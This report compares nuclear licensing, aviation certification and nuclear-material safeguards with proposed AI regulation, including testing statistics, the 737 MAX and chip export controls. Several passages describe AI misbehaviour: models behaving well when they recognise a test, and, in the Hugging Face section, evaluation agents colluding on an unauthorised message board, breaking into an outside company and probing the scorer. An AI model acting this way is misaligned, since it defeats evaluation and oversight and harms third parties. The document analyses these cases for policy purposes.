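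The critics of nuclear licensing have since won much of the political argument. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the agency's rules. His order required the NRC to decide on new reactors within eighteen months and to cut the role of its expert advisory committee to the legal minimum. The following month he dismissed one of the commissioners. Supporters of the order expect faster decisions on designs that reviewers already understand, while opponents fear that staff will approve weak applications to meet a deadline. The order required proposed rules within nine months and final rules by November 2026, so anyone who now offers "the nuclear standard" as a model for AI has to specify whether they mean the rules before or after this revision.

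The order also directed the NRC to reconsider the assumption that every dose of radiation, however small, adds some risk of cancer. Analysts use this assumption to calculate the cancer deaths from a reactor accident, mostly among large numbers of people who would each receive a small dose. If the NRC drops it, the calculated risk of an existing plant will fall without any change to the plant, and a new design could meet the 1986 cancer goal with weaker barriers.

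## Aviation: certification, delegated inspection and accident investigation

Aviation regulators can check their safety calculations against experience far more often than nuclear regulators can, because airlines operate tens of millions of flights a year and officials investigate nearly every serious accident. Manufacturers must show that catastrophic failures are "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as no more than one per billion flight hours. People who want a measurable safety standard for AI often quote this number.

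Certification is an official finding that a product's design meets a standard. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes this finding for each new type of aircraft. The manufacturer and the FAA first agree on which rules apply, and the FAA writes special conditions for features the rules do not cover. The manufacturer then proposes how to show compliance with each rule, for example by calculation, laboratory test or test flight. The FAA, or people acting on its behalf, check the results. If the design passes, the FAA issues a type certificate. It also approves the factory, and each aircraft needs its own certificate before it can fly. The FAA can suspend any of these certificates or order repairs across a whole fleet.

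### One failure in a billion hours

The safety assessment begins with a list of what the aircraft's systems do, such as moving the rudder or warning of a stall. For each function, engineers ask what would happen if it stopped working or worked at the wrong moment. They call each harmful result a failure condition and rank it by severity. A minor failure condition, which adds a little to the crew's work, may happen up to once in 1,000 flight hours. The limit is once in 100,000 hours for a major one, which noticeably reduces safety margins, and once in 10 million hours for a hazardous one, which might kill or badly injure a few people. According to Sassofia (2023), an aviation training company, the current definition of a catastrophic failure condition is one that would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The limit for these is once in a billion hours.

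Regulators derived the figure of one in a billion flight hours from accident records. Airliners used to have roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, so the target for all systems together became one accident in 10 million hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that if a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each may account for only a hundredth of that total, or one accident in a billion hours. The figure of 100 is a round assumption, not a count from a real aircraft.

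A fleet of a thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years logs 90 million hours. A failure condition exactly at the limit would have about a 9% chance of occurring at least once in those hours. This fits the verbal definition that Sassofia (2024) quotes, under which nobody expects an extremely improbable failure during the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type.

Manufacturers calculate the frequency of such failures with fault trees, as nuclear engineers do, but the rules do not rely on these calculations alone. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), an earlier edition of its guidance, told designers to assume that any single part could fail on any flight, and to make sure that the aircraft could still land safely. Regulators took longer to address hidden failures. A backup valve, for example, may have been broken for months before the main valve fails and the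 crew discovers both faults at once. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) acknowledged that the old rules did not prevent certification of an aircraft in which a hidden failure and one other failure could cause a catastrophe. Manufacturers must now limit the likelihood of such combinations.

The FAA also accepts that the probability of some hazards cannot be calculated. Its current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), exempts emergency lighting and some evacuation equipment from the probability rules because evacuations vary too much for anyone to work out how likely each kind is. The agency requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. An AI agent that accepts almost any task from almost anyone poses the same difficulty.

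### Software without a failure rate

Fault trees work well for pumps and sensors, which wear out at rates that engineers can measure. Software doesn't wear out, but it contains faults from the start and fails when an input exposes one of them. The aviation industry therefore assigns each program a level based on the worst failure it could contribute to, from A for catastrophic to E for no effect, and demands more careful work at the higher levels.

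Under DO-178C, the software standard the FAA accepts, a level A program must meet 71 objectives. Developers write down what the software must do, link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and look for code that doesn't correspond to any requirement. Someone other than the author must do much of the checking. The tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Because these tests are so expensive, critics have asked for better evidence of their benefits.

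None of this produces a failure rate. DO-178C offers no guidance on predicting one because the available methods, in a passage quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". The one-in-a-billion limit therefore applies to a flight control system as a whole, but the reliability of its software is assumed in the calculation. According to *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, software usually lacks rigorous proof of dependability in the most critical roles, where the requirements are close to the limit of what anyone can demonstrate.

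Kierans and colleagues recommend that AI developers follow the model of DO-178C, which requires documentation and outside validation. They argue that the standard has helped innovation by making liability more predictable, but concede that an AI model, unlike aviation software, may gain unforeseen abilities or pose risks while it is still in development. This difference affects the core of the standard, which is that engineers can trace each line of code to the requirement it serves. Nobody writes a model's weights line by line, so nobody can trace them in this way. Records of training data, tests and design decisions would still help an investigator after an accident, but they would be weak evidence that the model does only what its developer intended.

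### How long a test would take

Running software and counting its failures would take too long to show that it fails less than once in a billion hours. Suppose that a program fails at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, testers need a failure-free run long enough that a program failing at rate λ would have only a 5% chance of completing it. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 0.05 gives T ≈ 3/λ. For one failure in a billion hours, that is about 3 billion hours, or some 340,000 years. If the program fails once during the test, the total rises to about 4.7 billion hours.

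The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli made a similar argument decades ago in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Running one copy until it failed would take more than 1.1 million years on average, and running 10,000 copies at once until one failed would still take 114 years.

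Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to fix each fault as it is found, plot the falling failure rate and extend the line to predict when the program will be reliable enough. In data from an earlier experiment, one program became much more reliable as its developers removed faults. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

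The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority result. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence on 27 versions of one program with a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than it predicts. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, so their versions can share a cause of failure, as reactor barriers can. Testing is unlikely to reveal the problem at the failure rates that matter. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a hundred-year test would probably miss it.

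The conclusion has exceptions. Butler and Finelli calculated that testers could reach the one-in-a-billion level in about 16 months if a system receives one input a day and they can try an input every tenth of a second. A flight control program handles ten or more inputs a second, so this doesn't help aircraft designers much. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, showed that reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case. Because measurement is unlikely to be practical everywhere, he expected standards to leave it out and warned that companies that only follow a standard may then miss chances to reduce risk.

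### Thirty thousand clean trials

An AI company can run thousands of copies of an agent at once, so it can test a modest limit on the agent's failure rate within days. To show with 95% confidence that the agent fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, the company needs about 30,000 trials with no failures, or about 47,000 with one.

Whether that limit is good enough depends on the kind of failure. If customers give the agent a million tasks a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 allows 100 failures a day. That may be tolerable for misfiled invoices, but it would be unacceptable for attacks on another company's computers. Establishing a stricter limit of one in a billion tasks would require 3 billion clean trials. Someone must also judge whether each trial was clean, which is hard when an agent has taken hundreds of steps and may have hidden one of them.

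The result also holds only if the tests resemble real use. A test engineer knows roughly what weather and loads an aircraft will meet, but an agent's users keep inventing new tasks, and some will try to make it misbehave. If the company drew the 30,000 tasks from last month's use and then connected the agent to customers' bank accounts, the tests would provide little evidence about how it would behave next month.

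A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said it thought it was being tested. Suppose that a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and that it recognises 99% of them. Only 300 of 30,000 clean trials would then provide evidence about its behaviour in real use. Those 300 support a limit of 1 in 100, which is a hundred times higher than the limit the company believes it has shown. If the model recognises every test, the trials provide no such evidence. Aircraft parts don't pose this problem, and the aviation standards contain no method for dealing with it.

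### A proposal to certify AI by statistics

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) try to apply the aviation standard to AI despite these difficulties. They complain that the main AI laws and frameworks require risk to be acceptable without specifying how much risk is acceptable. Under their plan, a public authority first sets a maximum failure probability and the range of inputs to which it applies. The developer then tests the system against both, and no outsider needs to see the model's internal workings.

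The tester starts with an input that the model classifies correctly, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered copies. For each copy, the tester records the model's confidence in the wrong answer it rated most likely. If these scores follow a bell curve, the tester can use the curve to estimate how often the model would choose a wrong answer, even if it never did so in the sample. The tester repeats this for many photographs, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

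The plan's example is an automatic braking system limited to one failure in a billion hours, with that limit divided among causes such as glare, lens scratches and sensor noise. Levy and Perl describe how the certification would work but do not report a measured failure rate for a real system. Their margin for error comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula that does not take the rarity of failures into account. Reducing the margin to one in a billion with 99% confidence would require ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) samples, or about 2.3 billion billion. At a million photographs a second, the test would take about 73,000 years.

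The bell curve is also least reliable in its extreme tail, where the rare failures are. For networks of about 300 artificial neurons, the method's estimates were off by less than 1% compared with exact results. That is accurate enough for a system that fails one time in ten, but it is no evidence that the method can estimate a failure rate of one in a billion. For language models, random typing errors often produced scores that did not follow a bell curve, and Levy and Perl accept that the method could not support a certificate in those cases. They also exclude deliberate attacks and inputs outside the agreed range, both of which an agent on the open internet would meet.

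The first stage of the proposal is more useful than the second. An authority that had to publish a maximum failure probability would make the decision that Khlaaf and West accuse AI companies of making for themselves. It could then enforce moderate limits with ordinary testing. Levy and Perl cite work by Stanovsky and colleagues in which small changes to the format of a harmful request made leading models switch between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time. Tests can detect switching at that rate with far fewer than a billion samples.

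### The Boeing 737 MAX

Levy and Perl repeat a 2011 claim that no airliner has crashed because software certified under the DO-178 standard failed. Software has since contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, but the claim may still be literally true because that software met its requirements.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them further forward. In some steep manoeuvres, the engines made the nose rise too easily. Boeing added a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

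Congress has long allowed the FAA to delegate certification work, partly because the agency has never had enough engineers to do it all. At Boeing, employees paid by the company approved designs on the FAA's behalf. The FAA was supposed to review new and critical items itself. On the MAX, it kept most of the certification plans at first, then handed most of them over to Boeing, including the safety assessment of the system that contained MCAS.

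The mistakes began with the severity ranking. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS command within seconds and correct it, so it did not rank the failure as catastrophic. The lower ranking made it easier to justify relying on one sensor. During development, Boeing also increased the largest single tail movement MCAS could command from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees and extended the system to low speeds. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that key FAA certification engineers had not known about the change. Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Engineers could have followed DO-178C fully and still have built the wrong program, because the standard is for checking code against its requirements, and the requirements were wrong.

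On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS repeatedly until the aircraft dived into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The FAA told pilots how to respond to a similar malfunction and let the MAX keep flying. In December FAA analysts estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nothing changed. Boeing was still working on new software when Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346. China grounded the MAX the next day, and the FAA followed on 13 March, after most other countries. The American grounding lasted twenty months.

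Delegated inspection failed here even though the inspectors, who were Boeing engineers, knew the aircraft well and had more expertise than the FAA's engineers. But their employer had a schedule to meet. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that 39% of the authorised inspectors who answered an internal Boeing survey had felt undue pressure. Congress then passed a law in 2020 that tightened the FAA's control over delegation. The law also required the FAA to make applicants document failure modes and the time pilots need to respond, the assumptions that had escaped review, and the FAA's current guidance reflects this. An AI regulator short of experts would probably have to delegate too, and it would at least need to know when a company had changed a system after assessing it.

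In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States because two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS. Boeing avoided a trial by agreeing to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, and to improve its compliance. In 2022 a jury acquitted the former chief technical pilot, the only person prosecutors took to trial. In 2024, after a panel blew out of another MAX in flight, the department said that Boeing had broken the agreement. The company agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms. A new agreement in 2025 did not require a guilty plea, but it required about $1.1 billion in penalties, payments to victims' families and safety spending. O'Connor dismissed the charge that November. He wrote that he did not think the agreement served the public interest but that he lacked the authority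 to refuse. Some of the families challenged the dismissal.

### Why accident investigators do not punish

Under international aviation rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame or liability. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and the FAA regulates aviation. The NTSB can examine wreckage, demand records, issue subpoenas and interview staff. Its reports on the cause of an accident are not admissible in lawsuits for damages, but prosecutors and victims' lawyers can gather their own evidence.

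The separation makes people more willing to talk, since a mechanic who expects to go to prison will say as little as possible. It also lets investigators criticise the regulator, as they must when the regulator certified a dangerous design. The drawback is that the NTSB can only recommend changes. The FAA's 2024 rule on system safety addresses recommendations the NTSB made in 1999, 2002 and 2014. The oldest followed the 1994 crash of a USAir 737 near Pittsburgh, which killed all 132 people on board and was probably caused by a jammed rudder. The FAA ordered changes to the 737's rudder controls in the meantime, but it took 25 years to issue the general rule.

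A near miss leaves no wreckage for investigators to learn from. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Washington and hit a hill, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The FAA responded by inviting pilots to report their mistakes, but many did not trust an agency that could take away their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976.

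Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a pilot who reports a violation to NASA within ten days normally escapes a fine or suspension if it was not deliberate or criminal and did not cause an accident. NASA removes the names before it shares the report. The FAA gives up some penalties and in exchange learns about errors it would otherwise never have discovered.

AI companies could adopt the bargain, but anonymity would be harder to protect. There are many thousands of airline pilots, but so few leading AI developers that the details of an incident might reveal which of them reported it. An AI scheme would probably need to share reports of security holes only with other developers and the government, and to protect individual engineers from their employers as well as from the regulator.

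### An incident regime for AI

In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) borrows more of the compulsory parts of aviation regulation. His proposal has three phases, each with precedents in aviation, nuclear power and dual-use biology (research on organisms and techniques that could serve medicine or cause a pandemic).

In the preparatory phase, an AI provider writes a "national security case", a safety case limited to extreme threats such as help with a cyber attack on the electricity grid, before it releases a frontier model to the public. Ortega defines an incident as any event that weakens a claim in the case. If the provider has claimed that novices cannot use the model to attack a power station, and a novice does so, the provider must report it. The OECD's definition covers events that could plausibly lead to serious harm. Ortega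 prefers his own because an engineer on call at night may be unable to judge what is plausible but can check an event against a written claim. Ortega's definition includes near misses, as nuclear rules do. In 2024 an American reactor operator had to report that a secondary containment had not worked for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown.

The rapid response phase requires the provider to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. Reactor operators have between 1 and 24 hours to report an incident, depending on its severity, and laboratories have 24 hours after certain modified organisms escape containment. The agency would then coordinate the emergency response, for example by warning the grid operator.

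In the final phase, which Ortega calls hardening defences, the agency looks for the root cause. It could demand documents, logs and access to the model, including some of its internal workings, then order all relevant providers to change their procedures. Ortega's precedents include the NRC's fire rules, which followed the Browns Ferry fire, and unannounced inspections of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. His aviation precedent is less exact, because the NTSB has access but cannot make rules. Putting both powers in one agency would avoid a 25-year wait for a recommendation to become law. But it would make companies more guarded with investigators, who could use their answers to impose new duties, and Ortega does not propose immunity in return.

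He acknowledges that providers would have a perverse incentive to make fewer claims, because they would then have fewer incidents to report. He suggests that the agency could review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Broad claims would make it harder for providers to avoid reporting, but they bring back some of the vagueness he dislikes in the OECD's definition. He also does not specify how much evidence it takes to "weaken" a claim.

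Ortega's main argument for borrowing is that failures in all these fields could kill thousands of people within months. But similar harms do not guarantee that the same institutions will work. Aviation investigators can usually find out what happened because the law requires airliners to carry flight recorders built to survive a crash. An agency that demands an AI agent's logs will get a reliable record only if the provider kept the logs and the agent could not alter them.

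### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI. METR reported on 26 August, after a brief independent investigation, that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

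Ortega's regime would not have covered this incident, because it applies to AI systems that a provider has released to the public. These agents were still being tested, so OpenAI would not have needed a national security case, and the break-in could not have counted as evidence against one. Ortega notes that providers could in principle also write such cases for internal use. These agents were able to cause harm outside the company before any release, which is a strong reason to require providers to do so.

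The 24-hour deadline would also have started late. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. An airline knows almost at once that it has lost an aircraft, but a developer may not know what its agents have done unless it is watching them. A deadline that runs from discovery gives a developer little reason to watch closely, and Ortega leaves open how actively providers should look for incidents.

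OpenAI investigated itself, and METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, published their own reports on the same day. METR probably could not have analysed the agents' messages and reasoning without OpenAI's records, so the company under investigation was also the main source of evidence. Boeing also supplies evidence about its own aircraft, but the NTSB can compel it to. METR and Redwood had no legal power to demand records that OpenAI did not want to share, question its staff under oath or order changes to its training. They also could not inspect other developers to see whether their agents had done something similar.

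Some American states require developers to report certain serious incidents, but that requirement does not create a body to investigate them. Axios reported that Senator Hawley opened an inquiry in September. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, but they have no permanent technical staff like the NTSB's, and witnesses who fear public blame have good reason to say little. The Transportation Department must answer the NTSB's safety recommendations within 90 days and give reasons if it rejects them, whereas no official had to answer METR's report.

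## Controls on nuclear material and their use as a model for controlling AI chips

Nuclear inspectors visit sites on a schedule to check that no bomb material has disappeared, whereas aviation investigators start work after a crash. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to let the IAEA check all their nuclear material. The treaty lets five states keep their weapons, and those five open only some civilian sites to inspectors. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) explains that the inspections are meant to keep material in the other states out of military programmes. Copying this arrangement exactly for AI would exempt two of the five, the United States and China, whose companies train most frontier models.

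### How inspectors account for nuclear material

A state under full safeguards has to tell the IAEA how much nuclear material it holds, in what form and where. It also hands over the design of each plant, so that inspectors know where material could leave. The operator divides the plant into zones and measures whatever enters or leaves each one. About once a year it takes a physical inventory, and the inspectors compare the result with the books. They call the gap "material unaccounted for":

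material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A store that starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg should contain 110 kg. If the inventory shows 102 kg, the inspectors have to find out whether someone made a clerical error or took the other 8 kg.

At an ordinary power station, the gap between recorded and measured material should be exactly zero, because fuel arrives in assemblies with serial numbers that inspectors can count. Reprocessing plants, which dissolve used fuel to extract plutonium, handle liquids and powders that nobody can measure perfectly. Suppose such a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its annual balance has a standard error of 1%, or 80 kg. For inspectors to have a 95% chance of noticing a theft, with no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm, the theft would have to be at least about 3.3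 standard errors, or 264 kg. An annual balance is far too imprecise for a plant like this, so inspectors there take measurements much more often.

Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. After measuring a container, an inspector closes it with a seal that nobody can remove and replace without leaving a trace. If the seal is intact at the next visit, inspectors usually do not need to measure the contents again. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 checks in the field at over 1,300 sites.

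IAEA inspectors use a unit called the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of nuclear material a state would need to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kg for plutonium, and for highly enriched uranium it is the amount that contains 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and critics have long argued that a skilled designer would need less, so the IAEA's figure may be too high.

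The significant quantity determines how much missing material inspectors must be able to detect. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's rule for how soon they must detect it. Detection time should roughly match the time a state would need to turn the material into weapon parts, assuming it has already built and tested everything else it needs. Plutonium metal could become bomb components in a week or two, and the goal for fresh plutonium and highly enriched uranium is one month. The IAEA (2025) reminded Iran of the goal for enriched uranium in July 2025, after military attacks on Iranian nuclear sites. The goal for used reactor fuel, which needs chemical processing behind heavy shielding, is three months. The goal for low-enriched uranium is one year because a state would first have to enrich it further.

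Accounting works only on the material that inspectors know about. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while the IAEA was checking its declared stocks. The agency responded with an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Even so, certainty is hard to reach. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the protocol was in force alongside full safeguards in 137 states. For 75 of them the agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use, and for 61 it could vouch only for the declared material. (What other governments do when inspectors find a violation is a separate problem.)

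### Why the method needs a special kind of input

Uranium ore is fairly common, but less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. A state that wants a uranium bomb has to concentrate this isotope in an enrichment plant, and one that wants a plutonium bomb has to make the plutonium in a reactor. Both routes pass through large, expensive facilities that inspectors can watch. The material is also easy to identify because its isotopes emit radiation at different energies. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces with a cloth to collect particles, which can reveal higher enrichment than the operator declared.

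The IAEA's 8 kg figure for plutonium has lasted for decades because the physics of a chain reaction doesn't change. If the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb had fallen by two-thirds every year, the IAEA would have had to revise its inspection goals annually, and its measurements would soon have been too imprecise to meet them.

### The case for counting chips

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that compute is the part of AI development most like uranium. Researchers can copy data and algorithms endlessly, but a chip is in one place and has limited capacity, so its owner can keep others from using it. Frontier training takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, plus the power lines and cooling equipment to run them. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2023 there were only about 140 data centres in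 the size class that OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

The chips also come from very few companies. Nvidia designs more than 90% of the graphics processors in data centres, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures most of the advanced AI chips, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

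In one respect, chips would be easier to account for than plutonium. They are separate items, like fuel assemblies, so a correct count should leave none unaccounted for. Mauricio Baker, who studied the verification of nuclear arms agreements for lessons about AI, concluded in 2023 that governments could reduce the foreseeable difficulties to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed before. His conclusion depended on preparation, particularly secure ways to check what chips are doing without exposing their owners' secrets.

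Belfield proposes that governments give each advanced chip a unique identity, enter it in a registry, record who holds it and carry out random audits. An international agency would certify that a country regulates frontier AI properly, and countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. He suggests detecting secret training runs with a method from the researcher Yonadav Shavit, in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be running a computation its owner has not reported.

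### Where the comparison with uranium breaks down

In an appendix on the limits of their analogy, Sastry and colleagues write that a chip is, strictly speaking, like a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, because it does the processing and does not become the product. The product of a training run is the model weights. Inspectors can weigh the uranium that leaves an enrichment plant, but model weights can be sent out of a data centre over a cable without moving any chips.

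Copied weights also undermine chip controls more than a copied bomb design undermines nuclear controls. A state with a stolen design still needs plutonium, so knowledge alone has often not been enough to produce a weapon. Someone with stolen or published weights can skip the training run, when control of compute is strongest, and run the model on far fewer chips. Accounting for chips would therefore have to come with strict security for weights, and it could do little about a developer that chose to publish them.

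Chips emit no radiation, so border guards can't find them with a radiation detector. Their purpose is also harder to infer. Highly enriched uranium has few uses, but a busy data centre might be used to train a weapons model or to answer customers' questions about tax. Inspectors would have to examine the computations to know which, and Sastry and colleagues think that present techniques for this are probably too intrusive for rival states to accept.

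### Horowitz and Kahn's objections

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the comparison more completely. They argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that AI differs from nuclear technology in how widely people can use it, whether anyone can withhold an essential input, and how its strategic value grows.

Nuclear technology has one dominant military use and supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, while AI has uses in almost every industry. Horowitz and Kahn accept that a model might help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, but argue that a physics degree might too, and governments don't regulate degrees as they do weapons. Sastry and colleagues partly answer this objection by proposing to control only industrial-scale computing. The breadth of AI's uses still affects how much harm the controls would do. A country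 that loses access to enriched uranium can burn gas, but one that loses access to advanced chips may fall behind in medicine, software and much else, so it has more reason to cheat or find another supplier.

Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something nobody else can get. They think chips don't meet this condition because smugglers already move them, Chinese companies may eventually learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. They overstate the contrast when they trace nuclear control to scarce raw materials. The bottleneck was the enrichment plant, and Pakistan got past it with centrifuge designs that A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands in the 1970s. Nuclear exporters therefore also relied on a lead in technology that others could copy. But Pakistan needed years to build its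 plant and had few imitators, whereas chip exporters have to stay ahead of competitors drawn by an enormous market.

Even one crude nuclear weapon changes how other states treat its owner, so the significant quantity of 8 kg marks a real boundary. Horowitz and Kahn compare AI to aircraft carriers and electricity, which become more valuable as they improve but have no point at which a country suddenly acquires their full value. They allow that superintelligence might be an exception. If the comparison holds, no number of chips corresponds to one bomb, and any threshold for chips is an administrative choice.

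Leaks are also less serious for chips, for the same reason. One percent of the world's separated plutonium is enough for hundreds of bombs, while chip controls that let 1% of the chips through would slow a rival almost as much as perfect controls. Horowitz and Kahn agree that export controls can buy time, but they object to the hope of locking the technology away. They would rather build on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which coordinates the safe use of a technology that every country has.

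### A compute threshold that keeps moving

Regulators who want an equivalent of the 8 kg limit have mostly chosen a number of training operations. Belfield wrote in 2024 that 10^26 operations had emerged as the standard trigger for extra scrutiny. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of that period, can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 H100s would perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second and take 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days, to reach 10^26.

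If better algorithms triple efficiency each year, then after two years a developer can reach the same capability with a ninth of the operations, about 1.1 × 10^25, which is well below the threshold of 10^26. The same 10,000 chips could finish the run in about 32 days, or 1,100 chips could finish it in the original 290 days.

The IAEA bases its inspection schedule partly on conversion time, which is how long it would take to turn diverted nuclear material into weapon components. The equivalent for chips is the time needed to train a dangerous model. If training takes 290 days, counting the chips every six months might catch a diversion in time. If it takes 32 days, inspectors would have to count them about once a month, as with highly enriched uranium. If training time fell that much within two years, inspectors would have to count chips several times as often by the end of that period to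 give the same warning.

The tripling is only an assumption. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every 8 months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. Halving every 8 months is close to tripling efficiency each year. After two years, the run in the example would take 88 days at the slow end of the range and 10 days at the fast end. The estimate is also based on how well models predict text, which is a poor guide to when they can attack a power grid. Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that much of the measured gain came from the switch to a new model design whose advantage grows with scale, so small developers may have gained far less than the average.

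Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing such thresholds at least once a year, but regulators must still decide whether to raise or lower them. Belfield writes that the threshold should rise over time so that it covers only a few frontier systems. A regulator worried about a particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, would have to lower it as efficiency improves, and would soon be supervising many more companies. The IAEA never had to choose between these aims, because a superpower and a new nuclear state needed about the same amount of plutonium for a bomb.

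### Changes to the chip export rules

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited chip sales to most of the world, and the Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply. That December President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a chip one generation behind the best, to approved Chinese customers. The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) notes that the Justice Department announced a major operation against chip smugglers on the same day.

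By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries without importing any. In November 2026 Commerce began to close this gap. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that exporters now need a licence for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China. An operator can also need a licence if it starts using chips it already has for such a customer. The new rule covers who uses a chip's computing power as well as where the chip is, and officials can enforce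 it only if they know who is renting the machines.

### What prosecutors have proved about smuggling

Guilty pleas are the firmest evidence. According to the Justice Department, the Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports in a case involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, some of which never left the United States.

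The larger cases rest on allegations. In November 2025 prosecutors charged four people with sending hundreds of Nvidia chips to China, including at least 50 H200s, through a front company that Maruccia (2025), in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, identifies as Janford Realtor. In March 2026 they charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, who pleaded not guilty. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* values the servers in that case at about $2.5 billion. The servers allegedly went to China under the pretext of a sale to a company in Bangkok, and the conspirators allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels from real servers and put them on dummies to deceive compliance officers. An IAEA inspector with a radiation detector would have recognized a dummy fuel assembly. Shavit's puzzles are meant to give chips a comparable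 signature, since a dummy could not solve them.

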